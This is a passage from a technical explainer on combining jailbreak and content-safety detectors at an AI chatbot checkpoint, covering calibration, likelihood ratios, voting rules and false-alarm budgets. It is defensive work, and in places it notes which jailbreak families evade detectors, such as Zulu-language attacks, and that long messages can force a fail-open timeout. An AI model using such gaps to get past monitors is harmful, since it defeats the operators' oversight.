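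The guarantee also fails if the reference items don't resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. On each of four language models, they tested four detectors that read the model's internal signals and one that measures how improbable the text is. On one set of user prompts, the false-alarm rate was 12–20% for an activation probe like B and 12–27% for MTK, which compares a prompt's internal states with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. When they reset MTK's thresholds using real users' prompts, its rate fell to 3–5%.

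A single detector may need several reference sets. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that manage energy systems. The verifier's logits are distributed differently for different types of claims, such as those about voltage or storage, so *GridAnchor* computes each claim's p-value only against correct claims of the same type. A company could likewise keep separate reference sets for code and ordinary chat if its harmless code tends to score higher than its harmless chat.

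Bista and colleagues warn that a p-value isn't the probability that an email is phishing. The formula uses no jailbreaks, so A's 0.006 doesn't mean there is a 0.6% chance that the pirate message is harmless. A p-value also doesn't measure harm.

### Turning scores into probabilities

To get a probability, the operator needs labelled examples both with and without the target event. Calibration then adjusts the scores so that about 80% of the messages scored 0.8 contain the event. There are three common methods:

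- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, P = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), choosing a and b to match the labels as well as possible. Suppose that on the company's own traffic the best fit for B is a = 1.1 and b = −5.5. The pirate message's 1.2 then becomes a 1.5% chance of a jailbreak.
- Temperature scaling divides a logit by one number T before converting it, so P = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)). Values of T above 1 pull every probability towards 50%. A single number needs few examples to fit, but no value of T can move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. B's 1.2 stays above 50% whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't calibrate B for traffic in which jailbreaks are rare.
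- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It assumes nothing else about the curve's shape, so it usually needs more examples than the other two.

None of these methods can reverse the order in which a detector ranks two messages, and none can separate messages that the detector scored the same. When Bista and colleagues applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to the coarse scores from Claude and GPT-4o, and set thresholds on validation data, they got exactly the same verdicts as with the raw scores. This problem can be even worse for guard models that reason before they answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at 0 or 1, and that the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

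### How well calibrated are guard models?

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group a model's verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. A model that is always 95% confident but right 75% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

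Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad study of guard model calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on twelve public datasets: seven of prompts, four of replies, and one of jailbreak attacks with the replies they produced. They computed each model's confidence from the logits of its two labels. They left out commercial moderation services because those services' scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

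WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Error varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, and the original Llama Guard's ranged from 9% to 68%. Most of the models were overconfident.

In jailbreak attacks, every model that could judge both prompts and replies was worse calibrated on the prompts. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 on the jailbreak prompts, but its calibration error was 34.9%, compared with 13.1% on the replies. Llama Guard 3's calibration error was 46.2% on the prompts and 20.8% on the replies. These probabilities would therefore be least reliable for the messages that are most important to catch.

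Liu and colleagues then tried adjusting the scores without retraining the models. They fitted one temperature per model on a small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered the average error on replies for eight of the nine models, but by 3.3 points at most. Fitting the temperature on examples from the same collection as the test data helped more. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard's error fell from 28.6% to 26.0% with the temperature from the small dataset, and to 19.9% with one fitted on 100 matching examples.

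They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The operator gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats its answer as bias. Llama Guard 2 rated a space 98.9% likely to be safe and 1.1% likely to be unsafe. The operator corrects for this bias by dividing each new prompt's safe and unsafe probabilities by these two numbers, respectively, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A prompt that the model rated 10% likely to be unsafe would then be rated 91%, so this method can change the verdict, unlike temperature scaling.

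Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six models, by up to 2.9 points, and cut Llama Guard 2's error on the jailbreak prompts from 59.6% to 35.0%. But part of this improvement arises because the correction pushes a model like Llama Guard 2 towards "unsafe", which helps when nearly all the prompts are unsafe. On a dataset of only harmful prompts, Llama Guard 2's error fell from 30.3% to 14.8%, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about 70% of prompts are safe, it rose from 13.7% to 39.4%. WildGuard's average error over all seven datasets rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

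The guard models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and later work reports lower errors for some newer ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 8.75% for its own guard model and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* gives 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. Retraining can also help, though not always enough. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) made guard models more robust to rewording and cut the error of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one dataset, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 still had an error of at least 23%. Moving between kinds of input also remains a problem. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard model's confidence wasn't stable across interfaces, and that a rule sending low-confidence cases to a reviewer would have sent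 most of them.

General-purpose language models, which some operators use as judges, also need calibration. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six of them on seven datasets and found all six overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

A detector can have low calibration error and still classify items poorly. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones, and temperature scaling changes none of those verdicts. On a dataset that is half harmful, a detector that reported 50% for every item would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell harmful items from harmless ones.

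### Taking out the base rate

Hu made the datasets about half harmful so that false alarms and misses would count equally. But a calibrated probability holds only at the base rate of the data used to fit it. If messages scored at 90% are harmful 90% of the time in half-harmful data, messages with the same score would be harmful much less often in the company's traffic, where 1 message in 1,000 is a jailbreak.

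The likelihood ratio separates what the detector contributes from the base rate:

LR = P(output, if the event is present) / P(output, if it is absent)

For an alarm, this is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A catches 80% of jailbreaks and flags 1% of harmless messages, so its alarm has a ratio of 0.80/0.01 = 80. (This 0.80 is A's detection rate and only happens to equal its score for the pirate message.) To get the chance of a jailbreak, the company multiplies the odds before the alarm by the ratio:

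odds after = odds before × LR = (1/999) × 80 = 80/999

Odds of 80 to 999 are a probability of 80/1,079, or about 7.4%, although A's score was 0.80. If 1 in 100 messages were jailbreaks, the same alarm would mean a 45% chance of a jailbreak, but the ratio would still be 80.

A ratio of 1 means that the output is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against the event. B's silence has a ratio of 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3. The company can also calculate how much a detector's output says about an event that the detector wasn't built to find. If C fires on 3% of jailbreaks and 1% of harmless messages, an alarm from C has a ratio of 3 for jailbreaks. That puts C's output on the same scale as A's, which calibrating C for foul language can't do. (Whether the company may multiply ratios from several detectors depends on how far their errors overlap.)

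The figure of 80 applies to every alarm from A, whether the score was 0.71 or 0.99. With enough data, the company can work out a separate ratio for each narrow band of scores. If 4% of jailbreaks and 0.1% of harmless messages score between 0.78 and 0.82, the ratio for that band is 40, which gives the pirate message a 3.8% chance of being a jailbreak. On a test set that was half jailbreaks, the same score would mean a 98% chance.

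When the bands hold too few examples, the operator can convert a calibrated probability to odds and divide by the odds of the event in the calibration data. The 90% reported on half-harmful data is odds of 9, and the odds of the event in that data were 1, so the ratio is 9. At the company's base rate, a ratio of 9 gives a 0.9% chance of the event.

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues used logistic regression, the same curve as in Platt scaling, to turn each biometric matcher's score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. They list two advantages that apply equally to a checkpoint. The number means the same thing for every matcher, and the base rate and the weight given to each kind of error stay outside the matcher, so an operator can calculate the threshold instead of finding a new one whenever a component changes. This works only if the operator knows how each matcher's scores are distributed.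 Alonso-Fernandez, Raja and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics for Partial Face Recognition in a Global Pandemic* that one generally can't tell which hypothesis a single score, say 1, supports without knowing how matches and non-matches usually score.

Lek and colleagues' guard model produces such a number directly. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe, and its score is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. If both estimates were exactly right, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test could catch more unsafe text at the same false-alarm rate. To turn the score into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common. An operator would have to replace that assumption with a real base rate.

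Likelihood ratios still depend on which attacks people use. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on real users' prompts and ran it on Llama 2, where it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. MTK caught 93.6% of the attacks from AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak templates, which gives an alarm a ratio of about 17. It caught only 3.4% of the attacks that use the Zulu language, a ratio of about 0.6, so an alarm is less likely on such an attack than on a harmless prompt. A single ratio for "jailbreaks" averages over such families, and it goes out of date when attackers switch from one to another. The ratio also changes with the harmless traffic. If A's false-alarm rate were really 5%, its alarm would have a ratio of 16, and the chance of a jailbreak would be 1.6%.

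### Adding the harm

Probabilities of different events become comparable once somebody has said how bad each event would be. The expected cost of allowing a message is the probability of the event times the harm it would do. Blocking has a cost too, because the message may be harmless. With H for the harm of a jailbreak that gets through, and F for the harm of refusing a harmless request, blocking is the cheaper choice when

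P × H > (1 − P) × F

Suppose the company sets F at 1 and H at 50. After A's alarm, allowing the pirate message has an expected loss of 0.074 × 50 = 3.7, and blocking it has an expected loss of about 0.93, so the company should block it. If H is only 10, the expected loss from allowing it is 0.74, so the company should allow it. If a human review counts as a loss of 0.2 and the reviewer always decides correctly, review has the lowest expected loss in both cases.

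The company can now weigh foul language against jailbreaks. If C's calibrated probability of foul language is 95% and the company rates the harm at 0.1, the expected harm is 0.095. The expected harm for A's alarm is 3.7, even though the jailbreak is much less likely than the foul language.

H and F depend on what the chatbot can do, who uses it and what the company is willing to be responsible for. A company that never discusses them still makes a judgement about them when it picks a threshold. After A's alarm, allowing and blocking have equal expected harm when H is about 12.5 times F, so a company that blocks on every alarm from A is acting as if letting one jailbreak through were at least that many times as bad as refusing one harmless request. Writing down H and F lets others in the company see that judgement and argue with it.

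The company has to make the same judgement about severity grades before using them in the calculation. Suppose one message is certainly a grade 4 on D's scale, and another has a 20% chance of being a grade 6 and is otherwise harmless. If the company uses the grades themselves as harms, the expected harms are 4 and 1.2, and the first message looks worse. If it instead assigns harms of 1, 10 and 100 to grades 2, 4 and 6, the expected harms are 10 and 20, and the second looks worse. Microsoft's definitions of the grades are consistent with either set of values.

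## How can verdicts be combined without comparing scores?

A company that has no labelled examples and hasn't put a number on each harm can still run its checkpoint by verdict composition, which never sets one detector's score against another's. It has three steps:

1. Each detector compares its score with its own threshold.
2. The detector reports a verdict and a reason.
3. The checkpoint applies a stated rule to the verdicts.

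For the pirate message, A reports "block" because its score is above its threshold, and the other four detectors report no objection. Changing a detector's scale wouldn't affect these verdicts if the company converted the threshold too.

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for developers, applies these steps in a small content filter. Claude classifies a text as safe, review or block and explains its choice. Fixed rules then check for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses. The rules can raise a verdict to block but never lower one. In the sample run, Claude rates a friendly product comment as safe, but a rule detects an email address in it and raises the verdict to block. The record keeps both explanations.

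### Counting alarms

If detectors can only block or not block, the simplest rules count how many block, regardless of which ones. The table shows three such rules for three detectors.

| Detectors that fire | Any-alarm | Two of three | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| One | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Two | Block | Block | Allow |
| Three | Block | Block | Block |

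All three are versions of the k-of-n rule, which blocks when at least k of n detectors fire. The any-alarm rule sets k to 1, and the all-must-agree rule sets k to n.

The any-alarm rule assumes that each detector is accurate enough to block on its own. The detectors don't have to look for the same event, so E can stop a leaked key even when the other four raise no alarm. However, the false alarms from all five detectors add up.

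The all-must-agree rule assumes that every detector can recognise the event. This is reasonable for A and B, which look for the same jailbreaks. A catches 800 of the day's 1,000 jailbreaks and B catches 700, so both fire on between 500 and 700, depending on how many they both miss. If the company required A and E to agree instead, it would block a jailbreak only if the message also contained a secret key.

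Using a value of k in between treats the detectors as equally reliable tests for the same thing. This is another false equivalence when they look for different things. Suppose the company blocked whenever two of its five detectors fired. A stream of insults could set off both C and D and be blocked. But a polite jailbreak that only A detected would get through, and so would a leaked key, because only E looks for keys. Gosmar and Dahl's two-of-three rule likewise missed most of the attacks that Gemma had caught.

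Votes make more sense among detectors of the same event. With a third jailbreak detector, the company could take a majority vote on jailbreaks, then block if either that vote or any of C, D and E raised an alarm. The vote would still count a weak jailbreak detector's verdict as much as a strong one's. Weighting the votes by reliability would help, but it requires the same kind of labelled data as merging scores.

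### Two tests of the any-alarm rule

In *Cognitive Firewall*, Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping verdicts separate because an average can dilute a single strong signal. Their system protects a chatbot with four checks, or gates, all run by one small language model, Qwen3 8B. The intent gate checks whether a full answer would give the user something harmful. The context gate detects false claims of authority, such as a user pretending to be the developer. The consistency gate detects escalation towards a harmful goal over the conversation, and the output gate checks the chatbot's draft reply. Each gate returns one of two labels, and a danger label from any gate blocks the turn.

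Guida and colleagues compared this system with two defences that reduce a whole conversation to one score. The table shows, for each defence, the percentage of attacks that got at least one harmful reply and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that were refused.

| Defence | Direct requests | Gradual escalation | Goal split into innocent questions | Written by human attackers | Harmless prompts refused |
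|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 10 | 30 | 74 | 0 |
| Risk accumulated over turns | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Whole conversation rescored each turn | 0 | 6 | 24 | 50 | 14 |
| Four gates, any alarm | 1 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 8 |

The gates did much better on the last two kinds of attack, but the test doesn't show that the any-alarm rule was the reason. The gates' questions are more specific than those in the other two defences, and none of the reported variants averages the outputs of the same four gates. Guida and colleagues rebuilt both rival defences from published descriptions and set their constants by hand, while they developed the gates' instructions on some of the test conversations. Each attack set contains only 50 to 100 conversations.

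Their results from removing one gate at a time are better evidence against counting votes. Without the consistency gate, the share of escalation attacks blocked fell from 100% to 72%. Without the context gate, attack success on the four main sets didn't change, but the number of special false-authority probes blocked fell from 12 of 16 to none. No other gate fired on those 12, so a rule that required two alarms would have missed them all.

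An any-alarm rule can also lower accuracy. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a small guard model that answers several questions in one pass. The model judges whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. It can answer "benign" to either of the last two questions, and any other answer to them overrides a verdict of "safe". The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for five sets of prompts.

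| What can raise the alarm | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

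The average hardly changes because gains and losses cancel. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain mostly harmful prompts, so extra alarms there are usually correct. OpenAI's set contains mostly safe prompts, and the two overrides together lower performance on it by 6.1 points. Nearly all of the company's traffic is harmless too, so OpenAI's set is probably the better guide to what to expect.

Zaratiana and colleagues chose "safety or harm" as their default because it had the best average on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates its 0.7-point lead. The three answers come from one model that reads the text once, so they may share more mistakes than answers from separately built detectors would.

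GLiGuard has an override in the opposite direction for a chatbot's replies. If the model classifies a reply as a refusal, the verdict becomes "safe" whatever the safety check found. This avoids blocking refusals that mention a dangerous topic. But if the model mistook a harmful reply for a refusal, perhaps because the reply opened with an apology, the override would change a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe".

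### When the verdict can also be redact or review

A checkpoint that can redact content or hold it for a reviewer needs a rule for when detectors return different verdicts. The usual rule is to apply the most restrictive one. If one detector returns "review" and another returns "block", the checkpoint blocks the content.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) applies this rule to actions proposed by a company's AI agents. Each matching policy returns allow, review or deny. Deny overrides review, and review overrides allow. An action also goes to review if it matches no policy or lacks required evidence, such as an approved change ticket.

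On 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave never allowed an action that should have gone to review or been denied. Without the rule that deny overrides other verdicts, it wrongly allowed an action in 21% of all cases. Without the rule that unknown actions go to review, it did so in 13%. These numbers depend heavily on the benchmark, because its correct answers follow the same rules as VeriWeave and its cases include deliberate policy conflicts.

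A second test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on all of them, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it sent 30 of the 80 allowable actions to review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model without VeriWeave's rules, also made no false allows and sent only one allowable action to review, though it also sent to review three actions it should have denied. On this small set, strict precedence made more work for reviewers without preventing any more false allows than the language model did.

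Redaction is harder to rank by restrictiveness than these three verdicts. Suppose the company sets E to redact secret keys and D to send anything graded 4 or above to a reviewer. A user submits a chapter of a thriller that contains a violent threat and, by accident, a real key. If review outranks redaction, the reviewer approves the chapter and the key goes through. If redaction outranks review, the checkpoint removes the key and nobody reads the threat. Neither verdict includes the other, so the checkpoint has to redact the key and also send the chapter to a reviewer.

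The four verdicts are only partially ordered, because redact and review both fall between allow and block in strictness but neither is stricter than the other. The combined verdict should be the mildest one that is at least as strict as each detector's verdict. If one detector returns redact and another returns review, this rule gives block, which is stricter than either. Adding "redact and review" as a fifth verdict avoids this.

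| | Allow | Redact | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | Allow | Redact | Review | Block |
| **Redact** | Redact | Redact | Redact and review | Block |
| **Review** | Review | Redact and review | Review | Block |
| **Block** | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The checkpoint can apply the table to two verdicts at a time, and the order doesn't affect the result. Adding another detector can make the result stricter but never milder.

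Further duties, such as alerting a security team, would need still more combinations. A tidier design keeps the decision separate from the duties attached to it. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, do this in AgentBound, a framework that checks an agent's action against its access rights, its owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the target site. Each check returns a verdict, limits, obligations and a record of the policy behind it. Four rules combine the results:

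- The most restrictive verdict wins.
- Every limit applies.
- Obligations, such as redaction or human approval, add up.
- The record of where each judgement came from stays intact.

An action can go ahead only if the combined verdict permits it and the agent has met every obligation. So if an action requires both approval and redaction, the agent must still redact after a reviewer approves. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for the framework but report no results yet. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same separation, with allow, deny and approve as the decisions, where "approve" means that the agent must wait for a person's permission.

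### When a detector fails

A rule for verdicts also has to cover detectors that return none. Access-control software, which decides who may open a file or change a record, has had standard rules for this since the early 2000s. The best-known set is in XACML, a policy language from OASIS, an organisation that publishes technical standards. In version 3.0, a rule returns Permit or Deny if it applies, NotApplicable if it doesn't, and Indeterminate if an error prevents the software from evaluating it. The standard then offers several ways to combine the results, including these:

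- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does.
- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any rule does.
- First-applicable goes down the list in order and stops at the first Permit, Deny or error.

An alarm corresponds to Deny, so deny-overrides is the any-alarm rule plus a way to handle errors. The result from a detector that raises no alarm is closer to NotApplicable than to Permit, because the lack of an alarm from one detector shouldn't count as permission for the whole message. If it did, permit-overrides would let through every message that at least one detector didn't flag. Using NotApplicable also lets the company reserve Permit for explicit exemptions, such as a rule that allows its own security testers to send jailbreaks.

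XACML 3.0 also distinguishes errors by what the failed rule could have returned. Indeterminate{D} means that it could have returned Deny but not Permit, Indeterminate{P} means the reverse, and Indeterminate{DP} means that either was possible. Under deny-overrides, if another rule has returned Permit, an Indeterminate{P} doesn't change the result, because the failed rule could not have returned Deny. An Indeterminate{D} does change it, because the failed rule might have returned a Deny that would override the Permit. A detector such as A, which can only return Deny or no verdict, returns Indeterminate{D} when it fails.

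The table shows five cases. "Permit-unless-deny" is an XACML 3.0 rule that always gives a definite answer. The last column shows the older form of deny-overrides for combining whole policies, which OASIS now lists as legacy. For first-applicable, the order is the exemption, then A to E.

| Case | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Permit-unless-deny | Older deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
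| A fires, B times out | Block | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| A times out, the others are silent | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate | Allow | Block |
| D has nothing to grade, the others are silent | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Allow | NotApplicable |
| Exempt tester, A fires | Block | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| Exempt tester, A times out | Indeterminate{DP} | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |

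In the first case, B's timeout is harmless because A's verdict already determines the result. In the second, deny-overrides only reports the problem, so the company has to choose what happens next. Permit-unless-deny treats the missing result as no objection (it fails open), while the older deny-overrides treats it as an alarm (it fails closed).

The harm from failing open or closed depends on the detector. If A is down for an hour on an average day, about 41,600 harmless requests and 42 jailbreaks arrive in that time. Failing open lets through the 33 jailbreaks that A would have caught, except any that another detector stops. Failing closed refuses all 41,600 harmless requests, which is 100 times A's usual number of false alarms in an hour. The company could avoid both extremes by lowering B's threshold until A recovers. Failing open also lets an attacker get past A by making it time out,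 perhaps with a very long message.

In the third case, D abstains. If D grades only text and a user sends an image, the right result is NotApplicable. The consistency gate in the Cognitive Firewall treats the first message of a conversation the same way, because nothing came before it that could escalate. But if D declines to judge text because it can't grade the language, the text may still be harmful, so the result is Indeterminate{D} and the company should handle it like a timeout. The company can't tell these two situations apart if a detector reports 0 for both.

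When no detector fires and no exemption applies, most of the rules return NotApplicable, so the checkpoint needs a default. A chatbot would normally allow the message. VeriWeave sends the action to review, which suits agents that can change a production database better than a chatbot that handles a million messages a day.

In the last two cases, the rules conflict. First-applicable lets the tester through because the exemption comes first. If somebody moved A to the top while tidying the file, A would block the same tester. Deny-overrides gives the same decision in any order, but the software may stop as soon as it finds a Deny. OASIS warns that the duties attached to the decision can therefore vary with the order of evaluation. If A fired first on a jailbreak that also contained a key, the checkpoint might never run E or alert the security team. If the company wants every reason and every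 duty, it should run all five detectors before deciding.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that adapts XACML to formats other than XML, keeps these ways of combining decisions. It also sends obligations with the decision as separate notices, so "allow, but redact the key" doesn't have to be a separate verdict.

### No evidence and conflicting evidence

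Indeterminate{DP} means that an error has left both Permit and Deny possible, not that two detectors disagree. Deny-overrides doesn't record disagreement, because it combines a Permit and a Deny into Deny. In 1977, the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic that distinguishes missing information from conflicting information. He imagined a computer that collects reports about a statement from several sources. The logic gives the statement the value True if the sources have only called it true, False if they have only called it false, Both if they have called it true and false, and None if they have reported nothing.

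The company could use these values to record what A and B report about one statement, "this message is a jailbreak":

| A | B | Value | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | True | Block |
| Fires | Silent | Both | Send to review |
| Fires | Times out | True | Block |
| Silent | Silent | False | Allow |
| Silent | Times out | False | Allow |
| Times out | Times out | None | Retry, then fail open or closed |

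A retry may help with None, because the checkpoint lacks a result. It won't usually help with Both, because the detectors would probably return the same results again. A reviewer or a third jailbreak detector is more useful there. C, D and E don't appear in the table because they aren't sources about jailbreaks.

The pirate message gets the value Both if B's silence counts as a report that the message isn't a jailbreak. But B came close to firing, so its silence is weak evidence of that. The company could instead have B report "false" only when its logit is below, say, −2, and report nothing between −2 and 1.5. The pirate message would then get the value True, because only A would have reported anything. Belnap's logic combines reports but can't determine what should count as one. It also gives the same value whether one detector fires or ten do.

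### Proving that the rule works as written

Engineers can misread a rule stated in ordinary language, and a mistake in the code may not show up until two detectors disagree. For this reason, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson criticised XACML for relying on English prose and wrote a formal definition of how its policies combine.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) prove properties of their combining rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Tether controls agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Each rule returns allow, deny or no decision. If any rule returns deny, the result is deny, and if no rule matches, a default applies. A policy can also "require" another policy, so that both must allow the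 action, or "grant" from another policy, but a grant can loosen only the default.

Lean has checked four properties:

- Adding more rules can't undo a denial.
- If a required policy denies an action, no other rule, grant or default can allow it.
- The order in which rules appear doesn't affect the decision.
- A denied action doesn't change the security labels or privileges that Tether keeps track of.

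A company would want the first and third from an any-alarm rule, so that a new detector can't cancel an existing one's alarm and moving a line in a configuration file can't change a verdict. The proofs take Tether's description of what a command did as given. Sistla and colleagues use randomly generated commands to test whether that description is correct. On two benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack that consisted only of actions it could trace and violated the kind of policy it enforces. It also blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. At a chatbot's checkpoint, the detectors are a much larger source of error, and proving that A's alarm leads to a block doesn't help A recognise more jailbreaks.

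### What a threshold throws away

The main objection to verdict composition is that it discards the strength of the evidence. B, for example, raises no alarm whether its score is 1.4 or −4. If a message scores 0.69 on A and 1.4 on B, both scores are just below their thresholds, so the checkpoint allows the message. Two near misses from detectors of the same event may be stronger evidence than one narrow alarm, but the any-alarm rule gives them no weight.

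Using several bands for each detector preserves some of that information. Suppose the company calls A's scores low below 0.50, medium from 0.50 and high from 0.90. For B, medium starts at a logit of 0 and high at 3. A table then gives a verdict for each combination:

| | B low | B medium | B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A low** | Allow | Allow | Block |
| **A medium** | Allow | Review | Block |
| **A high** | Block | Block | Block |

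The message with two near misses now goes to review, and so does the pirate message, which A scored at 0.80 and B at 1.2. If B had scored it at −4, the checkpoint would have allowed it. Like single thresholds, the bands give the same verdicts after any rescaling of the scores, as long as the cut-offs are converted too.

But adding bands means the company has to choose actions for more combinations. Two detectors with three bands each give nine combinations, and five give 243. Many of those would be too rare to check against real examples, which is another reason to combine detectors of the same event first. The more bands there are, the more the table resembles a comparison of scores. If the company chooses "review" when A and B are both medium but "allow" when A is medium and B is low, it has judged that B's drop from medium to low is enough to offset A's medium result. It makes these judgements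 separately for each cell, without claiming that 0.80 and 1.2 are on the same scale.

Labels don't remove the need for a cut-off either. Guida and colleagues point out that their gates have no numerical threshold to tune, but acknowledge that the gates' instructions reflect one view of what counts as harmful. A stricter operator would write different instructions and would have to test them like a new threshold.

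The any-alarm rule needs none of these extra bands. With the company's original settings, A fires on the pirate message, so the checkpoint blocks it and records A's score and threshold as the reason. B's score, just below its threshold, has no effect on the decision. The message was probably harmless, and the rule also blocks every other harmless message that sets off even one of the five detectors.

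## How should thresholds be set when any one alarm can block?

Under the any-alarm rule, a harmless message gets through only if every detector stays silent. Each of the company's five detectors stays silent on 99% of harmless messages. If their false alarms are independent of one another, all five stay silent on 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, and the checkpoint blocks the other 4.9%. For detectors with false-alarm rates f₁ to fₙ, the combined rate under independence is

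1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If any one of five detectors can block a request, and each independently flags 1% of harmless requests, a company that receives 999,000 harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreaks a day would refuse about 49,000 of the harmless ones, or 4.9%. With twenty such detectors, it would refuse about 18%.

False alarms may well overlap, because one violent short story can set off several detectors. The combined false-alarm rate is at least the largest single rate, here 1% or 9,990 requests, since the checkpoint blocks everything that detector flags. It is at most the sum of the rates, here 5% or 49,950 requests, which it reaches if no two detectors flag the same harmless message. The sum is the more useful limit for planning because it holds however much the false alarms overlap.

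### Dividing a false-alarm budget

A company can also start from the total false-alarm rate it will accept and work back to the thresholds. Suppose it is willing to refuse 1% of harmless requests, or just under 10,000 a day. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, gives each of the five detectors an equal share of 0.2%. The shares add up to 1%, so the combined rate can't exceed 1%. If the company knew the false alarms were independent, it could allow each detector 0.201%, so the method is only slightly stricter than necessary unless the detectors' false alarms overlap a lot.

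Some detectors can't be set to use an arbitrary share of the budget. E has no threshold, and the 1% of harmless messages it flags would use up the whole budget, so the company might have it redact instead of block. D has only a few possible thresholds. It flags 1% of harmless messages at grade 4 and, we suppose, 0.1% at grade 6. If E redacts and D blocks only at grade 6, that leaves 0.9% for A, B and C, or 0.3% each.

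Benign p-values turn these shares into thresholds. If A fires only at p-values of 0.003 or less, it will flag at most 0.3% of harmless messages on average. The pirate message has p-values of 0.006 from A, 0.015 from B and 0.030 from C, and D grades it 2. With equal shares, the checkpoint lets the message through.

The shares can also reflect how much harm a miss would do. If the company gives A 0.6%, B 0.2% and C 0.1%, the total is still 1%, but A now fires at a p-value of 0.006 and the checkpoint blocks the pirate message. (C's share equals the smallest p-value that 999 reference messages can produce, so the company would want a larger reference set.)

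Harm alone is a rough guide to dividing the false-alarm budget, because a detector that already catches nearly everything gains little from a larger share. The company should estimate how much more harm each detector would prevent if it were allowed a few more false alarms. For example, if ten more a day would let A stop two more jailbreaks, each with a harm rating of 50, A would prevent 100 more units of harm. If the same increase would let C stop 40 more abusive messages, each rated 0.1, C would prevent only 4 more. The company should then move budget from C to A until the gains are about equal.

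### Equal thresholds and equal false-alarm rates

Giving every detector a threshold of 0.5 treats them unequally, as a test by the gateway vendor API7 shows. Its gateway converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning, and blocks the message if it is too similar to an example on a list of forbidden requests. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* compares five embedding models on the same examples and test messages. The table gives the results for the English test messages, 75 attacks and 40 harmless messages. The last three columns use the lowest threshold for each model that refused no more than 5% of the harmless messages.

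| Embedding model | Highest score for an unrelated harmless message | Median score for an attack | Threshold | All attacks caught | Attacks in unrelated wording caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.43 | 63% | 40% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.448 | 0.47 | 47% | 20% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.664 | 0.63 | 59% | 20% |
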